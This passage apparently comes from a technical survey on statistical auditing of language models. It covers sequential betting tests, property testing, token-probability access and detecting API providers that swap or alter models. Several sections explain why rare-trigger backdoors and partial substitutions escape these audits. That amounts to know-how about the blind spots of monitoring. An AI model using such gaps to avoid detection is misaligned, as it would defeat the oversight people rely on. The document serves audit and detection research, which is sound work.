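Allowing a tolerance ε increases the number of samples the test needs. At ε = 0.0038, the division by exp(ε) removes 15 nats of evidence over 4,000 prompts, and the bets have to gain more than that for the wealth to grow overall. Richter and colleagues also state that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. On prompts without the trigger, the two models' scores have the same distribution, so the auditor can't expect to gain from betting on them.

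An auditor who watches for many kinds of harm at once needs stricter thresholds. Bharti, Pal and Sulam compare several ways of testing k streams of results. The usual method raises the alarm when the wealth in any single stream reaches k/alpha. With 100 streams, the threshold rises from 20 to 2,000, which requires about 2.5 times as much evidence. If many streams have gone wrong together, multiplying the streams' wealths detects the problem much faster, because every stream contributes. They also construct a combined test that does nearly as well as the better method in either situation.

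The problem is more serious when a language model proposes the behaviours to test. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, found that between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported by existing search methods were false. They used half of the query budget to propose patterns and the other half to test them on fresh responses. For each pattern they calculated an e-value, which is equivalent to the wealth in a betting test. If an auditor tests 50 patterns and wants at most 10% of the reported ones to be false on average, reporting a single pattern requires an e-value of at least 500, while reporting ten requires at least 50 for each.

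This brought the share of false discoveries down to about the intended 10%, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same budget. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the loss with DISCO, a method that sets the threshold by the number of patterns actually tested instead of a maximum chosen in advance. Its guarantee requires giving the program that picks the next pattern only a rough grade of the evidence so far.

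Betting can also measure how large a problem is. *SLICE* (2026) considers a provider that secretly answers a fraction of its queries with a cheaper model. The paper produces a confidence sequence for that fraction, which is a range the auditor can check after every response. One way to build such a range is to bet against every possible fraction at once and discard each fraction when the bet against it reaches 1/alpha.

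### Choosing the next input

So far the auditor has used past responses only to decide when to stop, but they can also guide the choice of the next prompt. With two known policies and a fixed number of queries, choosing prompts this way gains nothing in the long run. *Discrimination of two channels by adaptive methods* (Hayashi, 2008) proved that it leaves both the Stein and the Chernoff exponents unchanged. The auditor can achieve Stein's exponent by repeating the prompt with the largest D(P||Q). Because both policies are known, the auditor can identify that prompt before seeing any responses.

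If the auditor may stop early, choosing prompts adaptively can help even when there are only two policies to tell apart and both are known. Naghshvar and Javidi proved that it helps if and only if the best prompt for confirming a safe policy differs from the best one for confirming an unsafe policy. For example, suppose prompt A draws a harmful response from the safe policy 1% of the time and from the unsafe one 5% of the time, while prompt B draws a certain warning from the safe policy 5% of the time and from the unsafe one 1% of the time.

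| | D(P∥Q), nats | D(Q∥P), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| Prompt B | 0.041 | 0.025 |

An auditor who sends B while the policy looks safe and A while it looks unsafe gains 0.041 nats per response in either case. The best fixed plan alternates between A and B and gains 0.033, so choosing adaptively saves about a fifth of the responses. In an example from Naghshvar and Javidi, stopping early saves at least 61% of the samples, and adaptive choice saves 24% of the remainder. Coarse adaptation is enough, with one phase to identify the likely answer and another to confirm it.

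Chernoff's 1959 work on the design of experiments covers more than two possible policies. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) describes his randomised strategy and its optimality as the error limit goes to zero. At each step, the auditor finds the policy S that best fits the responses so far. The auditor then chooses how often to send each input so as to rule out the rival policies that would lead to the opposite verdict. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) presents the resulting rate of evidence as the value of a game between an auditor, who picks the proportions w, and an opponent, who picks the rival R:

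value = max over w of min over R of Σ w(input) D(S||R on that input).

The average number of samples is then about ln(1/δ) divided by the value, for a small error limit δ.

Suppose an unsafe policy differs from the safe one on either coding prompts or medical prompts, by 0.01 nats per response in both directions. While the policy looks safe, the auditor has to rule out both possibilities, and does best by splitting the prompts equally, which gains 0.005 nats per response against each. If the responses to coding prompts begin to look wrong, the auditor can send only coding prompts and gain 0.01 nats per response. For an error limit of 1%, the formula gives about 920 responses for a safe policy and 460 for an unsafe one. The unsafe policy would also take about 920 if the auditor kept splitting the prompts equally.

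The formula omits the samples needed to find a likely weakness before confirming it. This omission is harmless when there are only two possible weaknesses. With a million candidate triggers and no clues, the search takes nearly all the samples, and Chernoff's strategy cannot avoid that search.

Choosing prompts freely can also distort an estimate of the average harm rate, because the auditor will send too many suspicious ones. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) corrects for this in a test that chooses which responses to pay to have labelled. It starts from a prediction for every prompt and uses the labels to correct the predictions. It divides each correction by how often the auditor draws that prompt relative to the average, which keeps the estimated harm rate right on average. But a rarely drawn prompt gets a very large weight, and *Efficient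 Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this shrinks the largest permissible bet.

In practice, the largest gains come when the auditor doesn't know which prompts are informative. Bortolato tested this in an audit of a provider that advertises one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but sends some queries to a cheaper substitute. The prompts ask for random output, such as a colour, eight digits or six coin flips, because models differ in which answers they tend to produce. For every reply from the provider, the auditor generates eight replies to the same prompt from a local copy of the advertised model. The auditor then scores all nine replies and multiplies the wealth by nine times the provider's share of the total score. If all nine replies come from the same model, that share averages one ninth, so the bet is fair.

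The auditor then favours the prompts whose bets have been most successful, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. This took up to 61% fewer queries than choosing prompts at random, mostly because the auditor learned to ask for colours. False alarm rates differed from 5% by no more than chance would explain. When the local copy answered a randomly chosen prompt instead of the one given to the audited model, every run ended in a false alarm.

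Prior knowledge of the substitute helped even more, as long as it was correct. A scoring function trained in advance to recognise one substitute needed 23 to 50 queries to detect it, compared with 36 to 218 for functions that learned during the audit. In another test, the provider kept the advertised model but made its most common answers even more common. The function trained in advance never detected this, while those that learned during the audit detected it in every run, after 78 to 130 queries.

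## When the unsafe policy is not known in advance

A test designed for one kind of change can miss every other kind, as the scoring function trained to recognise a single substitute did. An auditor who doesn't know what form the unsafe policy takes needs a test that works against every form. Computer scientists study this problem under the name of property testing. The auditor knows P, the distribution of a safe policy's responses, and wants a test that will, with high probability,

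- pass the policy if its responses follow P exactly, and
- raise the alarm if they follow any Q whose total variation distance from P is at least d.

The test may give either verdict on a policy that differs from P by less than d. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, call this task identity testing, or uniformity testing if P gives all k possible outcomes the same probability. For example, an auditor might test for uniformity by asking a model for random six-digit codes, if the safe policy gives each of the million codes equally often.

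### Counting repeats

A few thousand responses are far too few to estimate a million probabilities, but the auditor can count how many pairs of responses are identical. Two responses match with probability Σ Q(x)². This is smallest, at 1/k, for the uniform distribution, as *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020) notes. If Q is at distance d from uniform, its probabilities deviate from 1/k by a total of 2d. The sum of the squared deviations is smallest when all k deviations have the same size, 2d/k, so the probability of a match is at least

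1/k + k × (2d/k)² = (1 + 4d²)/k.

At d = 0.1, every unsafe policy therefore produces at least 4% more matches than the safe one. A sample of 100,000 responses contains about five billion pairs, so the auditor can expect 5,000 matches from the safe policy and at least 5,200 from an unsafe one. The standard deviation of the count is about 71. With a threshold of 5,100 matches, each error rate is at most about 8% if the difference is spread evenly over the codes. To keep the two error rates within 5% and 1%, the auditor needs about 140,000 responses.

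Differences concentrated in a few outputs are much easier to detect. If a policy gives one particular code 10% of the time, 50 responses have about a 97% chance of containing a repeated code, compared with about 0.1% for a safe policy.

Goldreich and Ron proposed the test in 2000, but their analysis required on the order of √k/d⁴ samples, which is a hundred times √k/d² when d = 0.1. Paninski (2008), in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, reduced this to the order of √k/d² by counting the outcomes that appear exactly once. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, proved that the original count of matches achieves the same bound, up to a constant factor.

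### Why no test does much better

Paninski also proved that every test needs on the order of √k/d² samples. The proof uses policies whose difference can be detected only when the same output appears more than once in the sample.

1. Divide the k outcomes into couples and toss a fair coin for each couple. Raise the probability of one member to (1 + 2d)/k and lower its partner's to (1 − 2d)/k, with the coin deciding which is which. Every policy made this way is exactly d from uniform.
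2. The auditor doesn't know how the coins fell. A single response from a couple is as likely to be the raised member as the lowered one, so it provides no evidence. Neither does any number of responses that all come from different couples.
3. Two responses from the same couple provide a little evidence. Averaged over the coin tosses, two copies of the same outcome are 1 + 4d² times as probable as under P, and one copy of each partner is 1 − 4d² times as probable. For d = 0.1, these factors are 1.04 and 0.96.
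4. Among n responses, only about n²/k pairs come from the same couple. Combining their evidence, Paninski's calculation limits the total variation distance between the safe and unsafe records to

½ √(exp(16n²d⁴/k) − 1).

The two error rates add up to at least 1 minus this distance. With the error rates limited to 5% and 1%, a million codes and d = 0.1, any test therefore needs at least about 31,000 responses. The test that counts matches needs fewer than five times that number.

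If the auditor knew which half of the codes the coin flips had raised, about 390 responses would be enough to tell the policies apart, because those codes make up 50% of a safe policy's responses and 60% of the unsafe policy's. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor needs 1/d² = 100 samples when Q is known and √k/d² = 100,000 when it isn't.

Even a large difference cannot be detected until codes repeat. Suppose an unsafe policy never uses a randomly chosen half of the codes, which puts it at a distance of 0.5 from uniform. After 300 responses, the chance of no repeat is 96% under the safe policy and 91% under the unsafe one, so the two records would usually look alike.

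Detecting small differences this way takes a very large number of samples. If the policies differ only on triggers and the trigger rate is 0.1%, d is at most 0.001 and √k/d² is at least a billion. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) gives a test that needs on the order of √k/h² samples, where h² is the Hellinger divergence. If the safe policy never gives the responses that triggers produce, h² is about 0.0005, so the test needs on the order of two million samples. An auditor who could recognise those responses on sight would need only 2,995 inputs for a 95% chance of detection.

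### Stricter error limits

The usual way to make a test more reliable is to repeat it and take the majority verdict. To bring both error rates down to δ, this multiplies the number of samples by about ln(1/δ), or 14 for an error limit of one in a million. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) proved that the best possible number is only on the order of

[√(k ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ)] / d².

In the example with a million codes, the factor is then about 3.7 instead of 14.

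Counting matches doesn't achieve this, because an outcome that happens to come up many times adds a disproportionate number of matches. A simpler test achieves it by calculating the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the uniform distribution, and raising the alarm if the distance is too large. This test works even with fewer samples than outcomes, although researchers had assumed it would fail because the observed distance is then large even for a safe policy. With 100,000 responses, at least 900,000 codes go unseen and the distance exceeds 0.9 for a safe policy. But the average distance is 0.90484 for the safe policy and 0.90502 for the coin-toss policies at d = 0.1, a difference of nearly three standard deviations.

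### References that are not uniform

An auditor can turn any known P into a uniform distribution by splitting its common outcomes. If one response has a probability of 3% under P and another 1%, the auditor replaces the first with one of three labels, picked at random, and the second with a single label. When the policy follows P, all the labels are equally likely. Goldreich's version of this method also handles probabilities that don't divide evenly, but increases the number of samples needed by a constant factor. Identity testing is therefore never much harder than uniformity testing.

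It can be much easier. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, describe a bound that depends on P itself. It replaces √k with

(Σ P(x)^(2/3))^(3/2),

after leaving out the rarest outcomes, up to a total probability on the order of d. If 100 equally common answers make up nearly all of P, this quantity is about 10, however many other answers are possible. At d = 0.1 the test then needs on the order of 1,000 responses.

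An auditor who can only draw samples from the safe policy faces a harder task, called closeness testing. Common responses repeat often under both policies, and the auditor doesn't know in advance which responses are common. The table gives the number of samples up to constant factors.

| What the auditor starts with | Order of n | k = 1,000,000 and d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1/d² | 100 |
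| P | √k/d² | 100,000 |
| Samples from P | the larger of √k/d² and k^(2/3)/d^(4/3) | 215,000 |
| Nothing, and wants to estimate the whole distribution to within d | k/d² | 100 million |

In *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Uniformity Testing*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) found that the two terms in the third row also determine how many samples a uniformity test needs when the auditor doesn't know which outcomes are possible.

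All of these results assume that every response comes from the same distribution. That is true if the auditor draws each prompt at random, but not if a benchmark sends each prompt on a fixed list once. Each prompt then has its own distribution of responses, and the auditor wants to test the average of these distributions. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2023) proves that no test can do this reliably with one response to each of k/2 prompts.

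Their example has k/2 prompts and two policies. The first policy gives one fixed answer to each prompt, and no two prompts share an answer. The second policy picks at random between two possible answers to each prompt, and again no two prompts share an answer. Sampling one response per prompt yields k/2 different answers under either policy. Yet the second policy's average over the prompts is uniform over k answers, while the first policy gives only half of those answers.

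Collecting a second response to each prompt solves the problem. The auditor then needs on the order of √k/d² + 1/d⁴ prompts, and must record which responses came from the same prompt. Repeating prompts usually wastes samples when searching for a rare trigger, but this test requires it.

### Whole responses

A string of L binary choices has 2^L possible values, so the number of samples needed grows as 2^(L/2)/d². At d = 0.1, that is about 100,000 samples for 20 choices, 105 million for 40, and more than 10^17 for 100. Language is much more predictable than coin tosses, but even if each token in a 100-token response involves only as much choice as one coin toss, the response has 2^100 equally likely versions, and no auditor could collect enough responses to see repeats.

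Testing whole responses for any possible difference is therefore hopeless, at least for an auditor who can only sample complete responses and cannot make the model continue a chosen prefix.

### Tolerating harmless changes

Exact equality is also too strict a standard for many audits, because a test for it can flag harmless changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that even copies of the same model can differ considerably if providers run them with different software.

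A tolerant test must pass any policy within some distance t of P, and raise the alarm at any policy at least d away. Canonne and colleagues determined its cost to within a logarithmic factor. Let M be the larger of t/d² and (t/d²)². Up to constants, the number of samples lies between

√k/d² + (k/ln k) M and √k/d² + kM.

For a million outcomes and d = 0.1, this gives:

| Tolerance t | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
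|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 107,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 172,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.05 | 1.9 million | 25 million |

A tolerance of about 0.001 requires almost no extra samples. This is ten times the largest tolerance for which this was previously known, but still only a hundredth of d. With a tolerance of half of d, the number of samples is nearly proportional to k instead of √k.

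Tolerating harmless changes takes many samples because those changes can also produce extra matches. Suppose a tolerable policy gives one favourite code 5% of the time and is otherwise uniform. It is 0.05 from uniform, but it produces about 62,500 times as many extra matches as the coin-toss policies at d = 0.1. The auditor could exclude that code, but a tolerable change could also be spread over thousands of codes.

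Counting triples and larger groups of identical responses is of limited help. *A short note on (distribution) testing lower bounds via polynomials* (Canonne, 2026) constructs two families of policies, one close to uniform and one far from it, that produce the same average number of groups of each size, up to a size on the order of ln k. Only larger groups could distinguish the families, and seeing L copies of the same response takes on the order of k^(1−1/L) responses in total, which approaches k as L grows.

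The cost depends on what counts as a small change. Daskalakis and colleagues show that tolerance is free, apart from constant factors, if the auditor knows P and measures harmless changes by the chi-squared divergence,

Σ (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x).

When P is uniform, this divergence is k times the probability of a match, minus 1, so counting matches measures it directly. The test passes policies with a divergence of up to about d²/4, or 0.0025 at d = 0.1. Raising half of the probabilities by 4% and lowering the rest by 4% gives a divergence of 0.0016, which is within the limit. The policy with one favourite code has a divergence of about 2,500, so the test would reject it.

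This may be the better rule for a safety audit, because a rare response that becomes common deserves attention. But it requires a known P. If the auditor has only samples from P, even this rule needs at least on the order of k/ln k samples. Measuring harmless changes by KL divergence needs at least that many even when P is known, although KL is almost exactly half of chi-squared for small changes.

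KL divergence is also unsuitable for defining which policies the test must detect. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no number of samples is enough to detect every policy Q whose divergence D(Q||P) exceeds a given value, because a response that is impossible under P makes the divergence infinite even if Q gives it only once in a trillion times.

### Comparing only part of each response

The most practical way to reduce k is to sort responses into a few categories. With ten categories and d = 0.1, √k/d² is only about 300. *AgentProv* (2026) does this for AI agents, which act by calling tools such as a search engine or an email program. It gives the agent standard tasks and records only which option the agent chooses in each. With enough samples, its test can detect any difference in these choices. But it would miss an agent that called the email program as usual and sent the message to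 the wrong person.

Categories help only if the difference between the policies shows up in them. Suppose an auditor divides the million codes into two groups at random and compares the groups' frequencies. Under the coin-toss policies, the raised and lowered codes mostly cancel out within each group. The distance typically falls from 0.1 to about 0.0001, and detecting it would take on the order of 100 million responses, about a thousand times more than counting matches. To choose useful categories, the auditor has to guess in advance roughly what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which property testing was meant to avoid.

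Another option is to keep the text but compare it more simply. Gao and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart the average features of two sets of samples are. Features that distinguish every possible string will reveal any difference given enough samples, but they may detect little in a small sample. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred features without this guarantee, such as which token appears at each position.

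A test based on token positions compares how often each token appears in each position and ignores how tokens combine. Suppose a safe policy answers two questions "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half, while an unsafe one answers "yes, no" and "no, yes" equally often. The two policies never give the same pair of answers, so their distance is 1. But under both policies, each answer is "yes" half the time, so this test could never tell them apart.

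The test can also miss changes that it could detect in principle. When *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* applied it to smaller models whose weights had been stored at lower precision, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag an unchanged model about as often.

### Assuming structure

An auditor can keep all of each response and still need far fewer samples if the possible policies have a simple structure, such as a Bayesian network in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a result by Daskalakis and Pan for two such networks with the same pattern of dependence among m variables. If the networks are at least d apart, some variable and the few it depends on, taken together, differ between the networks by a Hellinger divergence of at least d²/(2m). The auditor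 can therefore test each of these small groups separately.

With this assumption, the number of samples grows only slightly faster than m. For 100 binary variables and d = 0.1, m/d² is 10,000, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of the groups, compared with an order of more than 10^17 without it. If d is measured in total variation instead, the difference guaranteed in some group is only about d/m, and detecting that would take on the order of m²/d² samples, or a million.

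This saving disappears if the unsafe policy breaks the assumption. Suppose a safe policy produces 100 independent fair coin tosses, while an unsafe one picks the last toss so that the number of heads is always even. The policies are 0.5 apart, but any 99 of the tosses have exactly the same distribution under both. A test based only on small groups of tosses would never detect the difference. Language models can also make a token depend on many earlier ones, so an auditor can't safely assume that every unsafe policy will be detectable from small groups of tokens.

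Recent work on stochastic languages (probability distributions over strings) tries to cover text of any length. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) assumes that the auditor can write P as a regular expression with probabilities attached. The auditor uses this expression to calculate a cutoff length that strings drawn from P rarely exceed, discards longer strings, and applies a tolerant test to the rest.

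The structure of P provides the cutoff but doesn't reduce the number of strings below it. Agarwal and colleagues set k to the alphabet size raised to the power of the cutoff plus one, and the number of samples includes the term k/ln k. For binary strings with a cutoff of 20, k is about 2.1 million and this term is about 144,000. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a cutoff of three tokens, the term exceeds 10^17.

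Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, apply the same approach to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They show how to approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and weighted transitions between them. The auditor could then test a model's output against an automaton. But the tables needed to build the automaton also grow exponentially with the cutoff length, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real language model. They argue that any method for capturing a transformer's output distribution over a realistic vocabulary will involve a similar trade-off.

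Their proof that the test accepts any policy within a given distance of the reference also has a gap. It relies on the difference among short strings being less than a third of that distance, but nearly all of the difference could be among short strings, so the proof works only for policies much closer to the reference. The test also checks only how many strings exceed the cutoff, so a policy that changed only the content of its longest responses would pass.

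## What access to token probabilities saves

An auditor who can only collect complete responses needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with response length. But language models write one token at a time, and some providers let an auditor either choose the beginning of a response, called a prefix, and sample the next token, or read the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Either kind of access lets the auditor compare two policies token by token instead of waiting for whole responses to repeat.

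### From tokens to responses

The chain rule turns differences between next-token distributions into the divergence of whole responses:

D(P||Q) = Σ over positions t of the average of D(Pₜ||Qₜ) over prefixes drawn from P,

where Pₜ and Qₜ are the two policies' distributions for token t after the same prefix.

Suppose an AI agent either answers a request at once or calls a tool. The safe policy answers at once 90% of the time and the unsafe one 80%, and their answers are identical. The safe policy uses a search engine for half of its tool calls and an email program for the other half, while the unsafe policy uses email for 90% of its tool calls.

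- Whether to call a tool: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037 nats
- Which tool to call: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats

The safe policy calls a tool only 10% of the time, so the total is 0.037 + 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.088 nats. A large difference therefore adds little to D(P||Q) if it comes after a prefix that the safe policy rarely writes.

The simplest way to estimate this divergence is to draw responses from P and average their log-likelihood ratios. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes replacing each sampled token's log ratio with the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. This estimate is also correct on average, and its variance is never higher. In the example, the variance is 5.5 times lower, so the auditor needs less than a fifth as many responses for the same precision.

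### Estimating total variation

Total variation distance has no chain rule, but Price and colleagues show that an auditor can still estimate it efficiently. The table gives the number of queries needed to get within d of the true distance for responses of L tokens, with at most K possible next tokens at each point. It omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| What one query returns | Order of the number of queries | L = 500, K = 20, d = 0.1 |
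|---|---|---|
| One sampled token after a chosen prefix | L²K/d² | 500 million |
| The probabilities of all next tokens after a chosen prefix | L/d² | 50,000 |

For a string of 100 binary choices and d = 0.1, an audit takes on the order of two million sampled tokens or 10,000 probability queries. Even a test of equality would take more than 10^17 complete strings.

The figure for sampled tokens depends on K, the number of tokens the model might choose, not on the size of its vocabulary. The Qwen models have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, but their developers recommend choosing from the 20 most likely. The number of queries the best earlier method needed depended on the whole vocabulary and on L³/d⁵, and comes to about 2 × 10^18 for 500 tokens.

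The method for probability queries uses the formula

d(P,Q) = average, over responses x drawn from P, of the larger of 0 and 1 − Q(x)/P(x).

1. The auditor draws a response from P.
2. The auditor reads the probability of each of its tokens under both policies and multiplies them to get P(x) and Q(x).
3. The response scores 1 − Q(x)/P(x), or zero if that is negative.
4. The auditor repeats this for more responses and averages the scores.

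In the agent example, an immediate answer scores 0.11, a search 0.6 and an email 0. The average of these scores, weighted by the responses' probabilities under P, is 0.13, which is the total variation distance. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so a few extreme scores can't distort the average, and 185 responses are enough to get within 0.1 of the true distance 95% of the time. The same number is enough for responses of any length, although longer ones take more queries to score.

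No method can improve on L/d² queries by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Price and colleagues divide the possible responses into many blocks. Within a block, both policies follow the same hidden sequence of tokens, and only the last token shows whether they differ. Each query reveals at most about one more token, so checking a block takes about L queries. Estimating to within d the share of blocks where the policies differ requires checking about 1/d² blocks.

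The lower bound for sampled tokens comes from a "rare escape" construction, in which both policies write a blank with probability 1 − 1/L at each step. Otherwise they write one informative token, drawn from a different distribution for each policy, and then only blanks. On average, only one query in L returns an informative token, and estimating the distance between the two distributions takes on the order of K/(d² ln K) such tokens. The auditor therefore needs at least about LK/(d² ln K) queries, or 330,000 in the 500-token example. The best known method needs about L times as many, apart from logarithmic factors, and nobody knows whether a better one exists.

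In a simulation with two artificial policies, sampling tokens took about 600 times as many queries as reading probabilities to reach an error of 0.05. Sampling is even harder on real text, where the least likely token in a typical 500-token response had a probability of about 0.0008. An auditor would have to sample the next token at that point more than 1,000 times, on average, to see it once.

### When the probabilities are noisy

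A server can report slightly different probabilities for the same prefix each time, because it processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. If the typical relative error is σ, the number of queries is on the order of

(L + L²σ²)/d²,

again apart from logarithmic factors. With no noise, this is L/d². A sampled token is an extremely noisy reading, which puts the probability of one token at 100% and of all others at zero. Its σ² is just below K, which gives the L²K/d² in the table.

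For a 500-token response, noise becomes the main factor in the number of samples needed when σ exceeds about 4.5%. Price and colleagues report errors of at most 1.9% for two widely used inference engines (the programs that run a model on a server). Noisy probabilities are therefore nearly as useful as exact ones for responses of this length.

The auditor has to average repeated readings of the token probabilities, because noise makes identical policies look different. When Price and colleagues compared two software settings that run the same code, the estimated distance between them kept shrinking as they took more readings. For two settings that differed, the estimate levelled off above zero.

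### One set of weights, two engines

Price and colleagues then measured the distance between the output distributions of the two engines, vLLM and SGLang, when both served the small model Qwen3-0.6B with identical weights. For 500-token stories, the total variation distance was 0.586. An auditor who knew both distributions could identify the engine from a single story 79% of the time.

About half of this distance came from stories containing a token missing from one engine's 20 candidates, which would also make the KL divergence infinite. The rest came from small differences between the engines' probabilities for the same token, typically about 5%. If these differences are independent, they add up over 500 tokens to roughly a threefold difference in the probability of the whole story.

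The distance depended heavily on the settings. It was 0.86 when the engines chose from five candidates and 0.45 when they chose from 100. With 20 candidates, it ranged from 0.37 for a coding prompt to 0.59 for the story. In another run, memory limits forced SGLang to process fewer requests at once, and the distance for the story prompt was 0.541. A distance between two providers therefore means little without the prompt, response length and server settings.

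Both engines have a built-in function for scoring finished text, but it can give the wrong probabilities because it does the arithmetic differently from the code that generates text. SGLang's function assigned zero probability to 37% of the responses SGLang had just generated. Price and colleagues avoided this by making each engine generate the same response again, token by token, and recording each token's probability.

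### Is the provider serving the right model?

Most auditors of commercial services want to know whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. A few hundred requests are enough to detect a complete replacement. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports an audit that sends five prompts 50 times each. Across all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, the average p-value was below 0.5%.

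Subtle changes and partial replacements are harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each API response with many from a local copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test to detect providers that replace the model on only some requests. The table compares these two tests with three from earlier sections.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per check | Reported performance |
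|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text, and samples from a reference | About 250 | Median power of 77.4% against altered weights and watermarks |
| Zhu and colleagues | Text, and the model's weights | 100 | Average power of 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Token probabilities, and earlier readings | 10, for one token each | AUC of 0.915 for small changes |
| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | Text, and earlier samples | 15, for one token each | AUC of 0.9 for small changes |
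| *API-TAIL* | Text, and the model's weights | 200 | Power of at least 69% against 10% replacement in 13 of 16 settings |

Power is the probability of detecting a change. Zhu and colleagues average it over every replacement rate from 0 to 100% of requests. AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a more suspicious score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. These measures are not comparable with one another.

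**Model Equality Testing.** Gao and colleagues sent 25 prompts about ten times each and allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. The test had a median power of 77.4% when it compared tokens, but commercial services often return only plain text, which the auditor has to compare character by character. With that comparison, the power for Llama 3.1 8B was 100% against 4-bit weights, 32% against a watermark and only 7% against 8-bit weights. The character-by-character test still found differences at 11 of 31 endpoints in 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of those endpoints were as far from Meta's weights as a completely different model would be.

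The test is also sensitive to trivial formatting differences. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to one provider's copy of Mistral 7B, it flagged the copy every time because the provider left out the space at the start of each response. With the space restored, it flagged the copy 21% of the time.

In their rank-based test, Zhu and colleagues send the provider 100 ordinary user prompts, once each, and generate 100 responses to each prompt with a local copy of the model. They score every response by the average log rank of its tokens in the local model's next-token predictions. If the provider is serving the same model, its response to a prompt is equally likely to take any place when ranked by score among the local responses. The test flags a difference when the provider's places across all the prompts are spread too unevenly. A dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the audit because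 the prompts look like normal traffic.

The test detected hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety training with an average power of 0.86 or more. Its average power against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral was 0.05, the same as the false alarm rate. The test also needs the genuine weights, which rules out closed models, and Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows how it works. It reduces each response to a single number, so it could miss a change in what the model writes that leaves the distribution of that number the same.

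The test by Chauvin and colleagues, which tracks the probabilities for one token, gives the clearest practical measure of what access to token probabilities saves. Each check sends the one-letter prompt "x" ten times. On a benchmark of slightly altered models, the test's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

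Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. The test also struggled to detect LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights, and it can't identify the cause of a change. The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but none of the providers they contacted would explain them.

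*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* shows how to get most of this saving from text alone, using prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely next token, but when two are this close, tiny fluctuations in the arithmetic determine which one it chooses, so the answer varies. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie.

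The auditor finds such prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Each later check sends five of the kept prompts three times each. With even ties, an unchanged model would give three identical answers to a given prompt a quarter of the time, but to all five prompts in only one check in 1,024. A model in which every tie had broken would give three identical answers to each of the five prompts in every check.

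The search found suitable prompts for between 73% and 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how much effort went into it. The method then detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One was at Together AI, whose change log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. But the test only detects changes made after the first samples, so it would miss a replacement the provider had made before then.

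### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers choose different sampling settings, add default system prompts and discourage repetition, often without saying so. To avoid false alarms, an auditor has to raise the threshold until every legitimate configuration passes. When *API-TAIL* applied such a threshold to adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test, neither test ever detected a provider that used the main substitute model for 10% of 200 responses.

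The new test measures how improbable each response is under a local copy of the advertised model, adjusts the temperature until the average is at its normal level, and counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. It relies on honest differences in settings usually shifting all the responses together, while a substitute model produces individual responses that remain improbable after the adjustment. On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

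Its power varied widely with the source of the substitute responses. With typical user requests, it detected 10% replacement of Qwen3.8-27B by the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, 69% of the time when the substitute responses came from one provider. When they came from the developer's own platform, it never detected 10% replacement and detected 25% replacement only 7% of the time.

### Harmless alarms and missed triggers

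All of these tests measure differences across the prompts the auditor uses, so a harmless change that affects every response is much easier to detect than a dangerous one that affects few. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared pairs of providers serving the same model and flagged 14 of the 15 pairs because of differences in numerical precision and low-level software. A backdoor triggered by 0.1% of prompts would change the average total variation distance by at most 0.001, compared with 0.586 for a change of engine.

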